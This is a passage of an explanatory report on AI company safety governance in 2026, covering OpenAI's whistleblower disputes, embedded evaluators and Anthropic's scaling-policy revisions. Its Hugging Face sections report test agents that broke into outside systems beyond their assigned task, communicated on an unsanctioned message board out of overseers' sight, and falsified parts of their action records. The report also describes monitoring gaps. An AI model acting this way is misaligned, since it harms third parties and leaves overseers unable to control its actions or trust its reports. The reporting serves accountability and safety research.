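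Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later revealed Microsoft's unapproved test in India, had left in April without signing. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. Chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove he knew. But OpenAI's standard exit letters contained the same threat, so other people at the company must have known.

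Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released former employees from the promise, unless both sides had made it, and began removing the clause from its paperwork. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because someone deciding whether to talk to a reporter could not know that the company would let them keep their shares.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough, because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

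- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

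The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories tried to limit it by accepting that people should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one existed. In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline. But a company hotline does not give employees an independent organisation to turn to. Four of the letter's signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously.

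### The emails to executives

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed the company's top executives with concerns that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of what the models could do. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that they sent the emails months before OpenAI's models first made headlines for attacking another company. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. When the article appeared on 29 September, OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on the problems people reported.

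In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, and it largely supports the two employees. The company says it already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. It did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat flattering, since OpenAI had been improving its monitors with hindsight.

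The emails may not have been about these tests, but the employees had identified the right kind of weakness, and the executives replied by talking about the schedule. Ethics staff interviewed at other companies had received the same response. OpenAI soon lost the time it had saved by hurrying, because the break-in led it to pause training.

### The alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as its shorter account, gives the dates:

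- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. It also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
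- **5 July:** The agents' activity had made an internal service crash. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used, and tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.
- **19 July:** Another alert led to a wider investigation. By then the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place mainly from 11 to 13 July, was over.

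Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

OpenAI staff had found the message board and were free to discuss it with colleagues, but eight days after the responders identified it, the leaders dealing with the crash still did not know about it. OpenAI needed a rule about who must be told, and someone with the authority and willingness to stop a test that was still producing useful results. A right to warn would not have solved this problem, because staff could already report the board without becoming whistleblowers.

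OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It has not explained why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June. It wrote in the technical report that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI was also careful about admitting fault. In the shorter account, it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it says only that they "could have". It had legal reasons to be careful. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Sabin adds that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests.

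### What METR could investigate

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

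METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's account. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many joined even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned task. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of what it had done, which matters for any company that relies on such records to supervise its models, though the falsification was only on a small scale.

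METR's independent investigators studied how the agents behaved from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI set those dates, which excluded what its staff had seen in May. METR did not investigate why OpenAI missed the warnings, and only OpenAI investigated how its staff and managers had behaved. The company's investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

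OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's private report contained over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, which gave them a reason to be tactful even without being paid. They were unusually frank in admitting that this had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. In their favour, they twice pointed out gaps in the data, and each time OpenAI invited them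 back and gave them more data.

METR wanted such investigations to become routine. In late July it had proposed that AI companies log cases in which their agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them.

### September's disclosures and Altman's promise

The agents had other targets besides Hugging Face. In September the public learned of incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of American government agencies. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner complain that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as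 we would have liked." The three writers work with whistleblowers or have themselves criticized AI companies, but the order of events supports them on Hugging Face, which announced the break-in before OpenAI had discovered its own part in it.

Concern had also spread among OpenAI's staff, and by early October 394 employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI uses "pacing" to mean holding back more capable models until its safeguards are ready. Two years earlier, no current employee had signed the right to warn letter by name. The number of signatures made the petition harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few dissatisfied researchers, though it gave the signatories no formal say over OpenAI's decisions.

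On 12 September Altman committed OpenAI to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Anthropic had just pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, which Altman called a great idea.

Until then, evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem began much earlier in development. Such tests also show little about whether a company's monitors are switched on or how its staff respond to an alert. Apollo Research sells its evaluation expertise and hoped to do this work, so it stood to gain from the argument, but OpenAI's own timeline supports it.

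*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, gives a fuller idea of what the promise might mean. Evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommended that they work inside the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. It wanted them to assess first how the company monitors and restricts its agents, and whether its models are aligned.

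OpenAI set out its own priorities the next day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them. This is standard practice for security flaws, where early publication can help attackers, but it is less obviously justified for a finding that managers ignored a warning. At the end of the month OpenAI also signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to independent audits.

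### The three dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. All three had close ties to the outside evaluators or to the effort to keep models' reasoning readable.

Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to agree on limits on models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" and helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

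OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They addressed it to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, the Safety Advisory Group that reviews the company's models, and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied sharing information outside the mandates of their jobs or leaking details to The Information for an article on OpenAI's new models, which they said had damaged their own work.

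Korbak wrote on social media that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

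OpenAI told Wang that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that IT had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 9 October OpenAI repeated that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

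### What outsiders cannot judge

OpenAI has good reason to keep some information secret, even from organisations it works with. Details of how it builds a model could help competitors, and those of a security flaw could help attackers. A safety researcher who shares either without permission may deserve to lose their job, even if they meant well.

It is harder to tell what counted as permission. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, but Korbak and colleagues say that the company was developing them during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent. The general rules on confidentiality may well have been clear even though nobody had decided what the contact for an outside investigator could discuss. To judge Korbak's case, an outsider would need to know what he told METR, what the rules were that day, and whether other employees had done the same without punishment, none of which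 is public.

OpenAI's silence makes its claim impossible to check, but it is not evidence that the company's reasons were false, because employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to publish details about former staff. The descriptions of what managers said in the meetings come from the dismissed employees, who naturally present their own conduct in a good light. Google also cited confidential documents when it fired Margaret Mitchell, and outsiders could not fully settle that dispute.

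The three cases may have different explanations. If Wang's account is complete, she made a minor mistake and reported it, which would not normally justify dismissal. But OpenAI alleges several violations and has not said which employee committed which. The board's safety committee could review the evidence privately and say whether it agreed with the decisions, which would give employees more information than two incompatible accounts.

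OpenAI said it did not punish anyone for raising concerns. But even if it fired Korbak purely for breaking a confidentiality rule, the next employee who works with METR will want to know what that rule forbids. Those who cannot find out may say as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former co-workers had already become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They had an obvious motive to describe the effect as severe, but clear rules would also help the company enforce its policies fairly.

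### The access evaluators received

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their cases as a pretext to end its work with METR or to restrict what evaluators could see. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three mainly assess how models behave and how well safeguards work, while Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it processes information.

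METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems the company's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice from the models' reasoning.

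The evaluators still have much less access than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

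This restriction matters because an evaluator who studied only models and test results might never learn what went wrong in the summer, when the two employees emailed their warnings about monitoring and the staff on call decided to let a test continue. A worried employee might also hesitate to approach an evaluator who then has to tell the company.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some terms that protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

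The clearest evidence on Altman's promise comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory and OpenAI partner that will review the company's alignment tests for six weeks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The Hugging Face attack was driven mainly by a model of this kind. The board's safety committee will receive the full report, including the findings withheld from the public, so someone outside management will see them.

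OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Korbak was unconvinced and called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to host them voluntarily, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September.

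Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as employee-level access. Anthropic, too, can require METR to remove some sensitive findings before publication.

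None of OpenAI's four agreements gives an evaluator the power to stop a test or a release. If evaluators disagree with the company about access or redactions, they can complain to its executives and then to the board's safety committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. Transluce was due to begin in early December 2026, with a broader assessment planned for early 2027. It has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

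## Anthropic: a written promise to pause, and its revision

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a much more conditional one.

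### An if-then rule

If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If those safeguards were not ready, it had to wait until they were. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

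People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on a rule like this, because it takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold. Engineers can also see from it what they must build before the next launch. Anthropic hoped this would make safeguards as hard to skip as any other requirement for releasing a product.

The first threshold to matter in practice concerned chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic found this surprisingly hard to test. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions well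 may be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards when it was unsure, and in May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for the relevant models. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described a second, slower check, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers. Under the plans, nobody would have permanent access to the weights, and an employee who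 needed them would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval.

Anthropic had its safeguards ready and did not have to pause. It says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the timeline, since Anthropic published its plans seven months before it needed the safeguards.

In the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that someone who wants help with a weapon is more likely to trick the model than to steal it. That argument is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic also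 disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

Anthropic had admitted to smaller lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

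### Who decides, and what the Trust can do

Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether it can go ahead with training or release. They have to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided.

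The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees elect some of the company's directors, and their share of the board grows over time to a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The trustees' powers over safety decisions have grown. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and they must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. The company must also brief them regularly. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that its competitors create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the assessment.

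In other cases the trustees cannot block a release. They could try to do so indirectly through the directors they elect, since a board can replace a chief executive. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, but pressure from staff and investors got him reinstated within five days.

Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report it anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The February 2026 policy promised to show the complete risk assessments to all staff with ordinary clearance. In July Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the evidence was highly sensitive.

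### What changed in February 2026

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic must delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
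| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Required safeguards for each threshold | Anthropic's own plans, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | No public roadmap | A roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months on all public models and the riskiest internal ones |
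| Outside scrutiny | Advice from outside experts | A published outside review, compulsory when a model is highly capable and the public report omits important evidence |

In the first situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their level of safety before it continues.

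Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic made clear in April 2026 that it may still pause in that case, but it has not promised to. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements in response to a rival, but only after the rival has released a high-risk system.

The industry recommendations contain much of what Anthropic once required of itself. For example, a developer whose models can greatly accelerate research should be able to show that even hackers backed by a powerful state are unlikely to steal them, and that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

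The risk reports are an improvement. Anthropic must assess its models together, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit where its practice has departed from its earlier reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical at first but changed his mind, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it did not have to disclose. Without the report, the public might never have heard about the hole in the classifiers.

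### The argument about competition

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would require safeguards from all developers by the time models became very dangerous. By 2026 it saw little sign of that in Washington.

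A single company might also be unable to achieve some safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, has defined a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which it describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its own higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because weakening the policy this way would have drawn far less publicity.

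Critics reply that a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it under pressure. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

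This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but in making it Anthropic concedes the critics' main point. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing puts a developer at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Alex Turner made much the same objection to Google's revision of its AI Principles. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless competitors overtook it, had not yet arisen.

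The company was getting closer to its thresholds, however. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Anthropic was open about this and said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Even so, the company rewrote the rule shortly before it was likely to become burdensome.

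The revision may also have removed the part of the policy that worked best. Anthropic says it built better classifiers because it needed them to comply. It hopes that publishing its roadmap and grading itself will have a similar effect. By early April it had met two of its goals, but these were to launch some ambitious security projects and to finish an internal report. Launching the projects was much easier than making them succeed will be, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for them.

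### The first outside reviews

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models that automate research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an update that accounted for those changes.

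METR's next review covered the risk that a model might work against the people using it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not do so or remove anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto gives a company a good deal of influence over a review, and METR expected different terms in future.

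The reviewers had to check 186 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In one section, Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. That may help to catch errors, but Anthropic's own policy warns that capable models might one day manipulate the evidence used to assess them, so Claude's review does not replace an outside one.

### The threshold for faster research

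METR's third review was about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats this as dangerous because models could help build better models, and other risks might then develop faster than anyone could prepare for them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. For this second route, automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

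Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, models become nine times as powerful in that year, by Anthropic's measure of scale. At twice the rate, they would become nine times nine, or 81, times as powerful in a year.

Anthropic had already changed this definition twice since February. In April it explained that it meant a doubling of overall progress, not the easier doubling of researchers' productivity. In July it added that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both changes excluded cases that a reader might have thought were covered. Anthropic said it was clarifying what it had meant, and the changes did not keep the company below the threshold for long.

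Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

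The public statement was not false, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the policy depended on whether the figure reached two, so readers needed to know how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

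METR published a larger study of the company's progress the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the evaluators worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models had been too low. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast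 as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, because details of how to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which passages it removed for which purpose. METR was still free to share its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing.

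Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling is a large effect. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. To double overall progress, they might have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. They also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, their labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of two to three. Cotra suggests that the figure may now be around ten, because the easiest ideas are found first. This estimate depends on a very simple model, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

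### What meeting the threshold requires

Early in November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, in an amended version of its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

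Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Under the July policy, its plan at this level is to do the following:

- carry out ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including misconduct by staff or models
- examine Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying what happens inside the model
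- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its findings in risk reports and have at least one independent expert organisation review them.

Anthropic would also have to delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors at this level had strong safeguards and Anthropic did not. Either condition would be hard to show while OpenAI is releasing models of similar ability and pausing its training after repeated security incidents.

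The 2025 policy contained a similar threshold, for models that dramatically accelerate progress, and Anthropic had promised not to continue without the required safeguards. The old rule would not necessarily have led to a pause, because the company might have had those safeguards ready by November 2026. But it would have had to show that they were adequate before continuing, whereas under the new policy it can continue while it works towards them.

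The most enforceable consequence is the outside review. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers highly capable models and leaves out evidence that readers need, an independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version, comment publicly and say whether the redactions were justified. However, Anthropic based its announcement partly on future models, so it may be able to argue that its current ones are not yet highly capable.

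### Why researchers left

Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026. Another researcher's resignation in September prompted him to explain why in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton agreed with that researcher that AI companies were about to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society, and feared that AI much smarter than people could permanently take control from humanity.

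Benton blamed competition, which "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its policy. Many safety researchers, he wrote, feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

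This is close to Anthropic's own reason for rewriting its policy, but Benton drew a different conclusion. He wanted independent organisations to check whether companies' safety frameworks met a minimum standard, and he wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving. Otherwise, he warned, a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He also thought companies needed legal protection to slow down together, because agreeing to do so might currently break competition law.

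Benton left to join METR. His knowledge of Anthropic could be useful there, though reviewers who know a company well may be too sympathetic to it. Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, which would exclude former employees who still hold shares.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's other major test came from a customer and concerned its limits on military use. The company had set these in its contracts because the Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

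In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February, the day Anthropic's revised safety policy took effect, he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept that condition. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued publicly that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of citizens would undermine democratic values.

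On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's terms. Elected governments decide how armed forces operate, within the law, and a commander would not want a supplier to forbid a lawful operation. The department also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since the company might change how Claude behaved after the military came to depend on it.

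But this does not fully explain the label. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, and a week before it declared Claude a risk, it was demanding permission to use Claude more widely. The department could answer that Anthropic's refusal showed how far the company would go to control its customers. Still, Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, which a company planning to sabotage a customer would not do.

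Anthropic kept these two prohibitions despite serious consequences, in the same week that it gave up its broader promise to pause. One likely reason is that the prohibitions were much easier to keep. They were short and specific, a customer had agreed to work under them, and Anthropic could refuse to change them without stopping its own research. Google, which had dropped its pledge on weapons the year before, accepted much weaker wording two months later.

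### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The two decisions concern different laws, so neither directly cancels the other, but they leave companies unsure whether the government may punish them for refusing its terms.

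On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile. Anthropic also said Hegseth had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that American firms will risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the ruling stands.

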